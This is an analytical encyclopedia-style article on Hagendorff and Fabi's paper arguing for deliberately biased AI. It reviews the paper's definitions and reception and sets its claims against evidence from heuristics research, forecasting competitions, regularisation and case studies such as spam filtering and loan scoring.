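# Hagendorff and Fabi's "Why We Need Biased AI"

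## The paper, what it means by bias, and how it was received

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out their rules from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. "Bias" in such a program usually means a fault. A program that learns from records of past loans or hiring can repeat the injustices in those records, and a large research field studies how to prevent this. In *Why we need biased AI* (2022), the cognitive scientist Sarah Fabi and the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argue that some biases make machine learning systems better, and that developers should add them on purpose.

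Hagendorff and Fabi want AI to have two kinds of bias. The first comes from heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to reach decisions with little of the available information. They want learning algorithms to copy some of these shortcuts so that the algorithms cope better with uncertain and changing conditions. The second comes from training data, which they want developers to select only from people whose behaviour is ethically desirable.

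The paper argues from psychology, ethics and other researchers' results, and adds seven case studies. Hagendorff and Fabi trained no model and ran no experiment. They call the work a first, tentative step and offer no technical framework for carrying it out. They conceded that it was still unclear how to combine simple heuristics with machine learning architectures in detail.

### The two versions

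Fabi and Hagendorff posted the preprint on 18 March 2022, with the subtitle *How including cognitive and ethical machine biases can enhance AI systems*. Two of its case studies look for human shortcuts in existing machine learning practice, and a third reviews attempts to add such shortcuts to algorithms deliberately. The other four concern ethics in social media feeds, online shops, self-driving cars and text generation.

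The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published the paper online on 13 February 2023 and then in volume 36, issue 8 (2024), pages 1885 to 1898. The journal version reverses the preprint's order of names to Hagendorff and Fabi (2024), although a note in the preprint credits the two equally with the ideas. Its shorter subtitle, *How including cognitive biases can enhance AI systems*, and its abstract both leave out the ethical half. Hagendorff has since moved to the University of Stuttgart, where he leads an independent research group on AI safety.

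At least one library catalogue lists the preprint under the journal version's identifier. This does little harm for the cognitive proposal, but the argument about ethically selected data appears only in the preprint. A citation of the journal version is therefore weak evidence that the citing author had that argument in mind.

### Three meanings of one word

Fabi and Hagendorff separate three things that people call bias.

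A *fairness bias* is a skew in data or algorithms that leads to unjust treatment of people or groups. In one well-known case, Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club" because it had learned from past hiring that favoured men. Gabriella Waters and Phillip Honenberger of Morgan State University give this example in their review *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025).

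An *inductive bias* is an assumption in a learning algorithm that lets it generalise beyond its training data. People make such assumptions all the time. Someone who has eaten well at a restaurant on three Fridays expects to eat well there on a Tuesday, because she assumes that the day does not matter. Her three meals are equally consistent with the kitchen being good only on Fridays.

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic way in which human judgement departs from a standard of rationality, such as logic or probability theory. For example, after a week of news about a plane crash, a traveller may decide to drive because crashes come easily to mind and he therefore overestimates how common they are. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic.

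The paper coins two terms that recombine these meanings. A "cognitive machine bias" is an inductive bias that imitates a human cognitive bias. An "ethical machine bias" is a deliberate skew of training data towards ethically desirable behaviour. With this second term, Hagendorff and Fabi reverse the fairness sense of bias, aiming to "reintroduce the idea of algorithmic discrimination in an altered, positive manner". The shared word makes the two proposals look more alike than they are. As Waters and Honenberger point out, a system can have one sort of bias without having another. So if a spam filter works better when it uses a human shortcut, that isn't evidence for training a self-driving car only on considerate drivers, and problems with the proposal about training data wouldn't count against the spam filter.

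### What Mitchell's argument proves

The title's strong claim, that we "need" biased AI, is best supported for inductive bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose paper Fabi and Hagendorff cite, argued that a learner without any inductive bias cannot generalise. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than its fit with the training examples.

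For example, suppose a learner has to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous by whether they have a red cap, a ring on the stem, and spots. These three yes-or-no features make 2³ = 8 kinds of mushroom. A rule assigns one of two labels to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the learner sees the correct labels for five of the eight kinds, it can rule out every rule that gets any of those five wrong. That leaves 2³ = 8 rules, one for each way of labelling the three unseen kinds. Mitchell called this set of remaining rules the version space.

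Four of the eight surviving rules label any given unseen kind edible, and four label it poisonous. Further examples reduce the number of surviving rules, but the split stays even. With *n* features and *m* kinds already seen, 2^(2ⁿ − *m*) rules survive, and half of them label any given unseen kind edible. A learner that uses only the data can repeat the labels it has seen but has no basis for predicting any others. To predict, it has to prefer some surviving rules to others, for instance the ones with the fewest conditions, and that preference is its inductive bias.

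So some bias is necessary. But of the eight surviving rules, exactly one gets all three unseen mushrooms right and exactly one gets all three wrong, and a preference for the bad rule is an inductive bias too. Waters and Honenberger argue that Mitchell's reasoning shows that a biased learner can do better than a wholly unbiased one, but not that more bias is better than less or that every bias is better than none. A learner that misjudges every new case is arguably worse than one that declines to answer. They add that a learner with an inductive bias is "biased" only in a thin sense, relative to the training data alone. If a mycologist's knowledge guides the choice of rule, the choice may be perfectly impartial by ordinary standards of evidence.

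The argument also isn't specific to *human* biases. Mitchell's examples of useful biases are knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the data came from, the intended use of the result, a preference for simple and general rules, and analogy with things learned earlier. None of these is a characteristic mistake of human judgement. Engineers also supply inductive bias whenever they set a neural network's number of layers or learning rate, usually without considering psychology. Every working network therefore already meets Mitchell's requirement, and Fabi and Hagendorff need a separate reason for making the bias human-like. Their reason is that simple rules which ignore most of the information sometimes predict better than complex models do, and that claim needs its own evidence.

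### The claim to be first

In their abstract, Fabi and Hagendorff describe the paper as "the first tentative step" towards explicitly re-evaluating the ethical significance of machine biases, and say it puts forward the idea of implementing cognitive biases in machines. Both claims seem overstated, given the work they cite.

Engineers had already implemented cognitive biases. Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa built two human reasoning biases into a spam classifier in 2018, and in 2020 Gadzinski and Castello combined simple human-style decision trees with neural networks to judge loans. Fabi and Hagendorff describe both systems in their third case study as explicit implementations of the kind they call for. They note that such papers were few, which is a fair description of the field in 2022.

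The paper's ethical re-evaluation of bias also had predecessors. David Danks and Alex John London complained in 2017 that popular and academic articles invariably presented algorithmic bias as something bad. They proposed a neutral definition of bias as deviation from a standard, so that one has to ask in each case which standard is meant and whether the deviation does harm. *Bias in Machine Learning – What is it Good for?*, a 2020 paper by Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, contrasted modelling the world as it is with modelling the world as it should be, and Fabi and Hagendorff adopt this contrast. They add the proposal to model the world as it should be by introducing bias into the data, whereas others remove it. This too had a precedent, as the preprint cites a 2021 article by Hagendorff for the idea of favouring ethically desirable features in data.

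The paper's remaining novelty is narrower but real. Fabi and Hagendorff turned scattered experiments into a general programme of searching the catalogue of human biases for ones worth copying, and they set it beside a programme for ethically selected data. Others were evidently thinking along similar lines to the first programme. In October 2022, seven months after the preprint, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, called for a research agenda on AI systems that "model, understand and possibly replicate human cognitive biases". Their main concern is collaboration, with machines that work better alongside people because they take into account how people actually judge. Fabi and Hagendorff focus mostly on prediction, though they also mention social uses, such as a game opponent that plays like a person or a simulated partner for practising negotiations.

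### Reception

OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature, counted 15 citations of the journal version by early 2026, about three years after it went online. That is a modest number, and papers are often cited only in a list of supporting references. Little published work discusses what Hagendorff and Fabi wrote. The clear example is the review by Waters and Honenberger, published in *Frontiers in Big Data* in October 2025.

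Waters and Honenberger mostly agree with the paper. They cite the journal version alongside Mitchell and other classics for the view that bias is often necessary or desirable, and they credit Hagendorff and Fabi with arguing that biases are essential to AI systems that serve their purposes. They do not test the proposal to build human biases into algorithms. About cognitive biases in general, they conclude that a bias can improve accuracy, but only if it suits the setting. Fabi and Hagendorff had said much the same in the preprint, where they deny that heuristics are inherently better. Waters and Honenberger caution, however, that once people accept bias as inevitable and often good, they may dismiss warnings about harmful biases.

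Waters and Honenberger disagree with Hagendorff and Fabi about the definition of bias. The journal version, as Waters and Honenberger quote it, gives "a common denominator for all types of biases": one can paraphrase any of them as a distortion, a tendency towards a particular value, a presetting, a deviation from a standard or a reduction of variety. (The preprint does not mention variety.) They object that these features need not occur together. Noise can distort measurements without pushing them towards any value, a process can lean towards a value that nobody preset, and something can deviate from a standard without becoming less varied.

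A defender could reply that the list contains an "or", so a bias needs only one of the features. This answers the objection to the list, but it leaves no common denominator, because a list of alternatives doesn't name anything that all biases share. The broadest item, deviation from a standard, might be a common denominator by itself. It is Danks and London's definition, but Waters and Honenberger find it too wide, because every crime would count as a bias for deviating from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would an athlete's performance in a failed tryout.

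Waters and Honenberger instead adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of a bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A coin is biased, for example, if heads and tails don't come up equally often as expected, even if nobody is at fault. The definition fits inductive bias well, since the surviving mushroom rules all agree with the data equally and the learner favours one of them. It fits less well when Waters and Honenberger extend it to plain inaccuracy, which they treat as a broken symmetry between a model and the thing it represents. Calling that mismatch an asymmetry is hardly different from calling it a deviation from a standard, so the unlucky athlete could again count as biased. Excluding him depends on the phrase "contextually relevant", which works only if somebody can say which symmetries are relevant.

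Waters and Honenberger (2024) made another criticism in the draft of *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that they posted in November 2024, remarking in a parenthesis that "straightforward error biases" were missing from Hagendorff and Fabi's three meanings. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has this sort of bias. It treats nobody unjustly, does not generalise from examples, and involves no human judgement. The published article omits the remark and uses Waters and Honenberger's own threefold scheme differently. Error, inequality and faulty process were the main classes of bias in the draft, whereas the article treats inaccuracy, unfairness and departure from a valid ideal of reasoning as the main grounds for finding a bias unacceptable.

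The dropped remark was still a good one. Hagendorff and Fabi's definition covers the bathroom scale as a distortion, but their typology has no place for such systematic error, which is what statisticians mean by bias in the bias-variance trade-off. That trade-off balances error from a model's fixed assumptions against error from its sensitivity to the particular training sample. Hagendorff and Fabi base much of their case for human-like shortcuts on this trade-off. Accepting bias in this sense helps a learner only when it avoids a larger error.

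## Why a simple, biased rule can predict better than a complex one

The case for copying human shortcuts starts from a dispute among psychologists about how good those shortcuts are. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people judge uncertain matters with a few heuristics, which lead to systematic errors. In one example, people hear that a man called Steve is shy and tidy. They judge how likely he is to be a librarian by how much he resembles one, and ignore that farmers far outnumber librarians. Tversky and Kahneman granted that heuristics are useful in general, but much of the research that followed catalogued mistakes. On this view, a shortcut saves effort but loses some accuracy.

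The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that people can't judge whether a heuristic is good or bad without considering the environment in which they use it. He and his colleagues call a heuristic *ecologically rational* if it suits the structure of that environment. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, illustrate this with a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger. She checks the clues she has, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. If that clue is whether a city is a national capital, she picks the capital and ignores everything else.

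Take-the-best gives the same answers as a linear model, which weights all the clues and adds them up, when each clue matters more than all the later ones together. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, for example, the last four add up to only 15/16, so they can never outweigh the first. This kind of agreement seems to be common. Wang and colleagues report that Özgür Şimşek analysed 51 real datasets and found that in half of them this condition, or one of two related ones, covered more than 90% of the decisions.

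Hagendorff and Fabi apply Gigerenzer's view to machines. They accept that the usual reason for shortcuts, saving effort, matters less for a computer, although simpler models do use less energy. Their main reason for using shortcuts is accuracy. They expect human-like shortcuts to help when a system has to predict under uncertainty, conditions change quickly, or training data are scarce. They don't expect a benefit in chess or Go, where the rules stay fixed and a program can play an unlimited number of practice games.

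### How error divides into bias, variance and noise

Ignoring information can improve a prediction because a model's error has several parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If the same model is trained many times, each time on a different sample from the same population, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the true average outcome. Its variance is how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. A model with many adjustable parameters usually has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but with little data it also fits chance patterns in its sample, which raises its variance.

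Suppose a café uses two models to forecast how many cakes it will sell. The simple one has a bias of 2 cakes and a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5, leaving out the noise that both models share. The flexible one has a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 9, so its error is 0.5² + 9 = 9.25. The simple model predicts better even though its bias is four times as large.

If both models get ten times as much data and their variance falls in proportion, the simple model's error drops only to 4 + 0.1 = 4.1, because more data can't remove its bias. The flexible model's error drops to 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15, and it becomes the better predictor once the café has a little over twice the original data.

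Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found the same reversal in real data. They used take-the-best and ordinary linear regression to predict which of two houses had sold for more, based on ten clues such as living space and number of bedrooms. Take-the-best was more accurate than the regression after 20 training comparisons but less accurate after 100.

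Changing conditions are a separate problem, because the formula assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data. Suppose an office next to the café closes. A model trained on ten years of sales may have very little variance and still forecast far too many cakes, whereas a rule that repeats yesterday's sales adjusts in a day. The rule succeeds because it ignores old data, and a complex model could do the same if its designers gave recent data more weight. Hagendorff and Fabi treat the two problems as one when they write that overfitting gets worse the more training and test data differ. Having few parameters helps a model when data are scarce, but when conditions change it has to adapt quickly, and it needn't be simple to do that.

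### Flu, customers and emergency rooms

Hagendorff and Fabi cite Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated the share of US doctor visits due to flu from people's web searches. Its developers searched 50 million queries for useful signals and combined 45 variables. The estimates correlated at 0.97 with official figures in a test on data from 2007 and 2008, but the system missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google then raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013, and Google closed the service in 2015 after two more updates.

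In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has no parameters, which predicts that the share of doctor visits for flu this week will equal the latest share reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule was also closer in most weeks in each of the ten US regions. They suggest that Google's system had learned to associate flu with winter, which made its estimates worse when swine flu came in summer, and that news reports led healthy people to search for flu.

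This is good evidence against one complex system, but weaker evidence for simplicity. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a linear regression that used the same CDC figure and re-estimated its two parameters every week, and it did as well as the rule. The CDC later revises its figures. On the initial reports, which a forecaster would have had at the time, the regression did slightly better, with an average error of 0.24 points against 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. Another simple rule, which repeated the figure from a year earlier, did badly, with an error of 0.73.

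The rule also had last week's official figure, which Google's system lacked. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues reported that a model combining Google's estimates with the delayed CDC data did better than either alone, so discarding the search data was not the best option. The econometrician Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, likewise doubts that simplicity makes forecasts more accurate, and asks whether the real advantage is adaptability.

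The hiatus rule from marketing predicts that a past customer will buy again only if she has bought something within a certain period. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm set the period at nine months, and researchers compared their rule with a standard statistical model of repeat purchases. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, while the model misclassified 27%. At the clothing firm, the error rates were 17% for the rule and 25% for the model. The two methods tied at an online CD shop.

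Hagendorff and Fabi report that the hiatus rule was more accurate than logistic regression and random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) in a larger test by Artinger and colleagues from 2018, which used 60 datasets. An abstract for a University of Lausanne talk, *Prediction with Smart Data*, on what appears to be the same study, makes the weaker claim that the rule won in "many" of the environments. It also gives a reason that has little to do with overfitting. In most of the datasets, the time since the last event was so informative that other variables added nothing, and small samples mattered less.

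Fast-and-frugal trees are short lists of yes-or-no questions, each of which can lead straight to a decision. Doctors in Michigan used a three-question tree to decide whether a patient with chest pain should go to the coronary care unit. In 2008 Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike tested such trees on 30 classification tasks from medicine, sport and economics. Hagendorff and Fabi list the study as an example of the "superiority" of simple models, but they report that the trees performed *similarly* to methods such as logistic regression. Similar performance still makes a tree useful to a doctor who wants a rule she can remember, but it doesn't show that the shortcut improved accuracy. In a later test on 11 medical datasets, reported in *Fast-and-frugal trees for decision-making* by Martignon, Hoffrage and colleagues, the trees outperformed the models that best fit the known data.

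The amount of data also matters. In simulations that Wang and colleagues describe, well-chosen trees could beat more complex statistical models until those models had about 500 training cases. Many medical datasets are smaller than that, but the training sets of most modern machine learning systems are far larger.

### The forecasting competitions

In a single study, researchers can pick problems that suit their favourite method. Forecasting competitions reduce this risk, because the organisers choose the data and keep the answers hidden. Hagendorff and Fabi rely on the M4 competition of 2018, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 series of figures such as sales or prices over time. They report that simple models predicted better than more complex ones.

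The organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), however, reported in *The M4 Competition* that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. Smyl (2020) built the winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Exponential smoothing is a standard method that averages past values, giving older ones less and less weight. The hybrid's error was nearly 10% lower than that of the benchmark, which averaged several simple statistical forecasts. The second-place method combined seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, and used a machine learning algorithm to set their weights.

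None of the six pure machine learning entries matched the simple benchmark, and only one did better than a rule that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season. But the two best methods were more complex than the benchmark, and Hagendorff and Fabi cite Smyl's paper to support the claim that complex models aren't clearly better at forecasting. Their statement that the organisers favoured combining simple statistical methods with machine learning is better supported. Spyros Makridakis, who founded the competitions, drew that conclusion in the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, where he calls single methods of either kind "of limited value".

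The next competition, the M5, ended in mid-2020, well before the preprint appeared, and its results were even less favorable to simple methods. According to *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), teams had to forecast four weeks of sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. They could learn from more than five years of daily sales, along with prices and holidays. Machine learning won, reversing the pattern of the earlier competitions. The best results came from neural networks and from gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones (*Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, 2023).

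The simple methods were still hard to beat. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) did better than the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts. Fewer than half beat a rule that repeats the last value. If every team had submitted its best attempt, 12.2% would have beaten the best benchmark. *M5 accuracy competition* attributes the difference to misleading scores on the data teams used to check their models. So a company that builds a complex model without much skill may well get worse forecasts than it would from exponential smoothing.

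The M5 result fits the claim that simple rules help when data are scarce, because Walmart's data were plentiful. It fits less well with Hagendorff and Fabi's broader advice that under uncertainty "one needs to make it simple". Daily sales of a single product in a single shop are very uncertain, and many of the series were mostly zeros.

Newer models may help even where data are scarce. Researchers pretrain them on many series from different fields, and the models can then forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. In 2025 Oleksandr Shchur and colleagues at Amazon published fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks on which the leading pretrained models were more accurate on average than exponential smoothing or repeating the last season's value. Amazon makes one of those models, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, a shop with three months of sales can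 now use patterns learned from thousands of other series where it would once have needed a rule of thumb.

### Simple rules as extreme cases of Bayesian models

Even where a heuristic beats a complex model, a method in between may beat both. Parpart and colleagues argue this using tallying, a heuristic that counts the clues favoring each option and ignores how much each clue matters. Someone using it to predict a football match might check which team stands higher in the league, won the last meeting, plays at home and has scored more goals lately, then pick the team that leads on more of these counts.

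A Bayesian model starts from a prior, which is an assumption about what the answer probably looks like, and adjusts it in the light of data. Parpart and colleagues built one on ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* of the clues to minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *θ*‖*w*‖²

Here *X* holds the clues and *y* the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training data, and the second penalises large weights. With *θ* = 0 this is ordinary regression. A larger *θ* means a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of each clue is known, for example that a higher league position never makes a team less likely to win.

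They then proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero but their ratios approach one, so every clue ends up counting the same. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter for picking a winner, so the model makes the same choices as tallying. They derived take-the-best in a similar way from a second model, whose prior suppresses information about how the clues overlap.

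Ordinary regression and tallying are therefore two ends of one scale. Parpart and colleagues tested the models in between on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show the strengths of heuristics. They trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, though two datasets were too small for 115, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. An intermediate model did best on all 20 datasets at every training size tested. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics work because they resemble a good prior, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

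Wang and colleagues, on Gigerenzer's side, answer a similar argument by other researchers. They point out that every model is a special case of some more general one, and that the general model is progress only if it is highly specified. This is a fair complaint about vague theories, but the models of Parpart and colleagues are precise and predicted better. A stronger reply is that somebody has to choose the strength of the prior, whereas tallying with known directions has nothing to tune. The simulations show that a good strength exists for each dataset, but they don't show that a learner with ten examples would find it, and a strength that suits this year's data may not suit next year's.

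Hagendorff and Fabi can accept most of this, since they want to combine heuristics with machine learning, not replace it. A human heuristic could serve as a prior that guides the model when data are scarce and loses influence as data accumulate. But they would have to give up the stronger claim they take from Gigerenzer, that there is no trade-off between accuracy and using less information.

### Large networks that ought to overfit

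Another objection is that Hagendorff and Fabi assume a network with too many free parameters will fit noise and predict badly. By 2022 machine learning researchers had good reason to doubt this as a general rule. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels. The networks memorised all the labels, which showed that they had more than enough capacity to overfit badly. Yet when the same networks learned from correctly labelled pictures, they also classified new pictures well.

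In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern now known as double descent. As they made a model larger, its error on new data first fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. The error peaked at about the size where the model could just fit every training example, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. If a network is already well past the peak, making it simpler can increase its error on new data.

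The best defence is that the formula still holds, since it only divides up the error. The rule of thumb that more parameters mean more variance does fail. When many settings of a very large network fit the training data equally well, training tends to find ones that also work on new data, and that tendency is an inductive bias. But this bias comes from the network's design and training, and nobody had to copy it from human judgement.

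These experiments also mostly test networks on new examples from the same source as the training data. They therefore challenge the argument based on scarce data and overfitting, but largely do not address the argument based on changing conditions. A network that has learned perfectly how people behaved before a pandemic can still be wrong about how they behave during one.

### Human biases or ordinary regularisation

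Engineers use the term regularisation for techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. One example is the penalty in ridge regression, which does not come from psychology. If simple rules succeed only because they regularise, their success is evidence for regularisation, and human biases are just one possible source of it.

Forecasters used exponential smoothing, or simply used the last value as their forecast, for statistical reasons long before anyone proposed cognitive machine biases. Katsikopoulos and colleagues connect the flu rule to psychology through research on how people rely on recent experience when conditions change. But their two-parameter regression used the same recent figure and predicted equally well, so the benefit came from the choice of data and not from imitating how a person would use it.

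The rules that researchers tested also differ from the biases that Hagendorff and Fabi list, such as anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one hears) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). None of the four main studies built either of these biases into a model. Wang and colleagues distinguish the heuristics they study, which specify where to look, when to stop and how to decide, from "one-word" labels such as availability, which they criticise for leaving these steps vague. The success of take-the-best therefore provides little evidence about whether a machine would benefit from confirmation bias.

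Hagendorff and Fabi borrow one argument specifically for human-like shortcuts from psychiatry. They cite research in which autistic people used fewer heuristics and tended to overthink routine decisions, and they hypothesize that neural networks, which also take in all the available information, may lack the same "gut feeling". The analogy is loose because a person who finds everyday choices tiring has a different problem from a model that fits noise. The studies also don't measure whether a shortcut lowers a network's error.

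Psychology could still help engineers find good assumptions. The managers' nine-month rule worked because they knew their customers, and tallying depends on knowing whether each clue counts for or against an outcome. Such knowledge is most valuable when data are too scarce to reveal it. To find out whether a human bias adds anything more, researchers would have to compare a model that has the bias with an otherwise identical one that uses an ordinary penalty, and tune both with equal care.

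## Human biases inside learning systems

According to Hagendorff and Fabi, engineers already use human biases without recognising them. Their first case study covers techniques against overfitting, which is when a network learns the accidental noise in its training data. Engineers remove features before training, stop the training early, or use a method called dropout. Hagendorff and Fabi count these techniques as implicit cognitive biases because all three limit information, and human heuristics also ignore information.

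### Dropout, early stopping and feature selection

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units, and each unit combines the outputs of units before it. In dropout, which Nitish Srivastava and colleagues described in 2014, the training program switches off a new random set of units at every step, often half of them, and adjusts only the rest. A layer of ten units allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the program in effect trains many overlapping smaller networks. After training, it switches every unit back on and scales down the weights, because each unit was present only part of the time. The full network then roughly averages the predictions of the smaller ones.

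Dropout has little in common with take-the-best, in which a person chooses the best cue. It removes units regardless of how useful they are, and only during training. The network uses all of them to predict. Dropout stops the network from depending on any one cue, since that cue may be missing at the next step. In linear regression, dropping inputs at random has on average the same effect as a ridge-type penalty on large weights. If dropout resembles any human heuristic, it is probably tallying, which counts every cue equally. Srivastava and colleagues took their analogy from sexual reproduction, where a gene has to work with a random set of other genes.

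Hagendorff and Fabi compare early stopping with the limited time people have for learning, and suggest that stopping early gives a network average concepts, rather like stereotypes. But engineers usually stop training when the error on a separate set of examples starts to rise, whereas a person with a deadline stops because time runs out. Even after early stopping, the network uses every input when it predicts.

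Feature selection is a better match, because the engineer keeps the most useful clues and discards the rest. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest take-the-best as a way to choose features. The match still isn't exact, because an engineer normally picks one set of features for a whole dataset, while take-the-best can decide each comparison by a different clue.

Almost all networks already have a cognitive bias if the term covers every technique that discards information. A narrower definition, on which the technique has to work the way the human shortcut does, excludes dropout and early stopping. Hagendorff and Fabi reply that existing techniques are unsystematic, and that engineers would do better if they drew on human biases deliberately. That may be true, but the success of dropout isn't evidence that drawing on human biases would help.

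### The metal token and the meadow

The second case study is about shortcut learning, in which a network solves a task using a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned to recognise the metal token that technicians place on patients, which differs between hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, so a network could guess fairly well from the token alone. At a new hospital, the network's score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Hagendorff and Fabi overstate this drop when they write that the network failed completely.

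Hagendorff and Fabi's other example is a network that recognised cows on meadows but not on a beach. They compare both networks with animals that rely on a single cue. A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that the disc seems to travel in a straight line, without calculating its flight. They argue that the networks were ecologically rational too, because each did well in the environment it had learned from, and that the experimenters were at fault for not supplying more varied pictures.

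They are right about the pictures. Nothing in the training data shows a network which of two equally good cues its designers had in mind. But the defence works only by changing the task. Doctors wanted to know which patients had pneumonia, and the network partly learned which hospital the patients were in. This shortcut suits only a particular mixture of hospitals, an environment that exists only in the dataset. Within a single hospital where every X-ray carries the same token, the token can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

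The defence is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend human-like shortcuts for conditions that change, but a cow detector that needs grass works only while conditions stay the same. The dog's rule carries over from one park to the next because geometry connects what the dog sees with where the disc is going, whereas nothing comparable connects cows with grass. They do concede that developers should aim for more than shortcut learning.

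### A spam filter with two human biases

The third case study covers systems whose designers deliberately copied human biases. *A machine learning model with human cognitive biases* (Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa, 2018) starts from two of them. Someone with a *symmetric bias* who has heard that rain makes the ground wet sees wet ground and concludes that it has rained, although a sprinkler could be responsible. Someone with a *mutually exclusive bias* who hears "if you don't clean your room, you can't play" concludes that he can play if he does clean it. Neither conclusion follows logically, but both are often right, and psychologists think such biases help children learn words quickly.

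Taniguchi and colleagues built the two biases into naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each word in an email as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a word appears in a share *s* of spam messages and a share *h* of legitimate ones. Naive Bayes counts the word as evidence for spam in the ratio *s*/*h*. They replaced these probabilities with ones from a psychological model of human inference, and with their definitions the ratio simplifies to

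(*s* + *k*) / (*h* + *k*), where *k* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*) / (2 − *s* − *h*)

If "casino" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, the ordinary ratio is 20. In the new model, *k* is about 0.44 and the ratio is only 1.42. If the word appeared in no legitimate mail, the ordinary ratio would be infinite and the new one about 1.45. This caution makes sense with a small sample, where a word can easily be missing by chance. But statisticians have long achieved a similar effect through smoothing, which adds a constant to the word counts. The human biases in this classifier therefore act as a kind of regularisation.

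Taniguchi and colleagues tested two versions of their model on two public collections of 5,797 and 2,893 emails. They used half of each collection as test data and trained the models on small samples. Some samples had 80 to 480 messages, split equally between spam and legitimate mail, while others had only 25 or 100 messages of one kind and up to 240 of the other. They compared both versions with ordinary naive Bayes, a neural network, logistic regression, random forests and a support vector machine (a method that looks for the widest gap between two classes). They judged the models mainly by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam.

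The enhanced version of Taniguchi and colleagues' model had the best F-measure overall, but in addition to the two human biases, it weights each word by how much of the text in each category the word makes up. The version with only the human biases beat ordinary naive Bayes in the first set of tests. But when it had just 25 spam messages to learn from, it caught less spam as the number of legitimate messages grew, a problem that ordinary naive Bayes did not have. Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that human biases alone are not powerful enough, and that a model may also need biases that don't come from human cognition. Hagendorff and Fabi credit the success to the two human biases and leave this out.

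The comparison with the other methods is also less clear than it looks. Taniguchi and colleagues set all three Bayesian models to assume in advance that spam and legitimate mail were equally likely, which probably helped the models when one kind was scarce. They report no comparison with naive Bayes at different strengths of ordinary smoothing. Such a comparison would show whether the psychological formula adds anything.

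A later study, *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases* (2021), put the same two biases into a different classifier and reported better results with them than without them. The models seemed to do well on data with attributes people can understand, such as measurements of iris flowers, and badly on sonar signals. The paper calls the link to understandable attributes speculative, but the pattern would make sense if human biases suit the kinds of things humans learn about.

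### Loans

The other deliberate design combined neural networks with fast-and-frugal trees, which are short lists of yes-or-no questions. Hagendorff and Fabi describe a 2020 system by Gregory Gadzinski and Alessio Castello in which the tree's answer about a loan was a probability of repayment instead of a yes or no. The networks supplied the uncertainty, and people who used the system made fewer overconfident predictions.

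A follow-up by Gadzinski and Castello (2022), *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, gives more detail on accuracy. It uses 4,445 short-term loans in the UK, of which borrowers repaid 71%. A plain decision tree used up to five questions, beginning with how long the applicant had held her job. Gadzinski and Castello then trained ten neural networks on the same five variables, studied what the networks had learned, and used the findings to improve the tree by hand. They swapped two questions in one version, and in another they also added two conditions, one of which required some savings from applicants with a fixed job.

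Across 100 random splits of the data, the plain tree classified 72.6% of the loans correctly, barely better than approving everyone. Both improved trees reached 76.6%, and logistic regression on all 13 variables did best with 79.1%, although its lead over the improved trees was not statistically significant. But the plain tree rejected 63.5% of the applicants who would have defaulted, more than any other method, while the improved trees rejected only 36.4% and 41.9%. A lender who loses far more on a default than on a refused customer might therefore prefer the plain tree.

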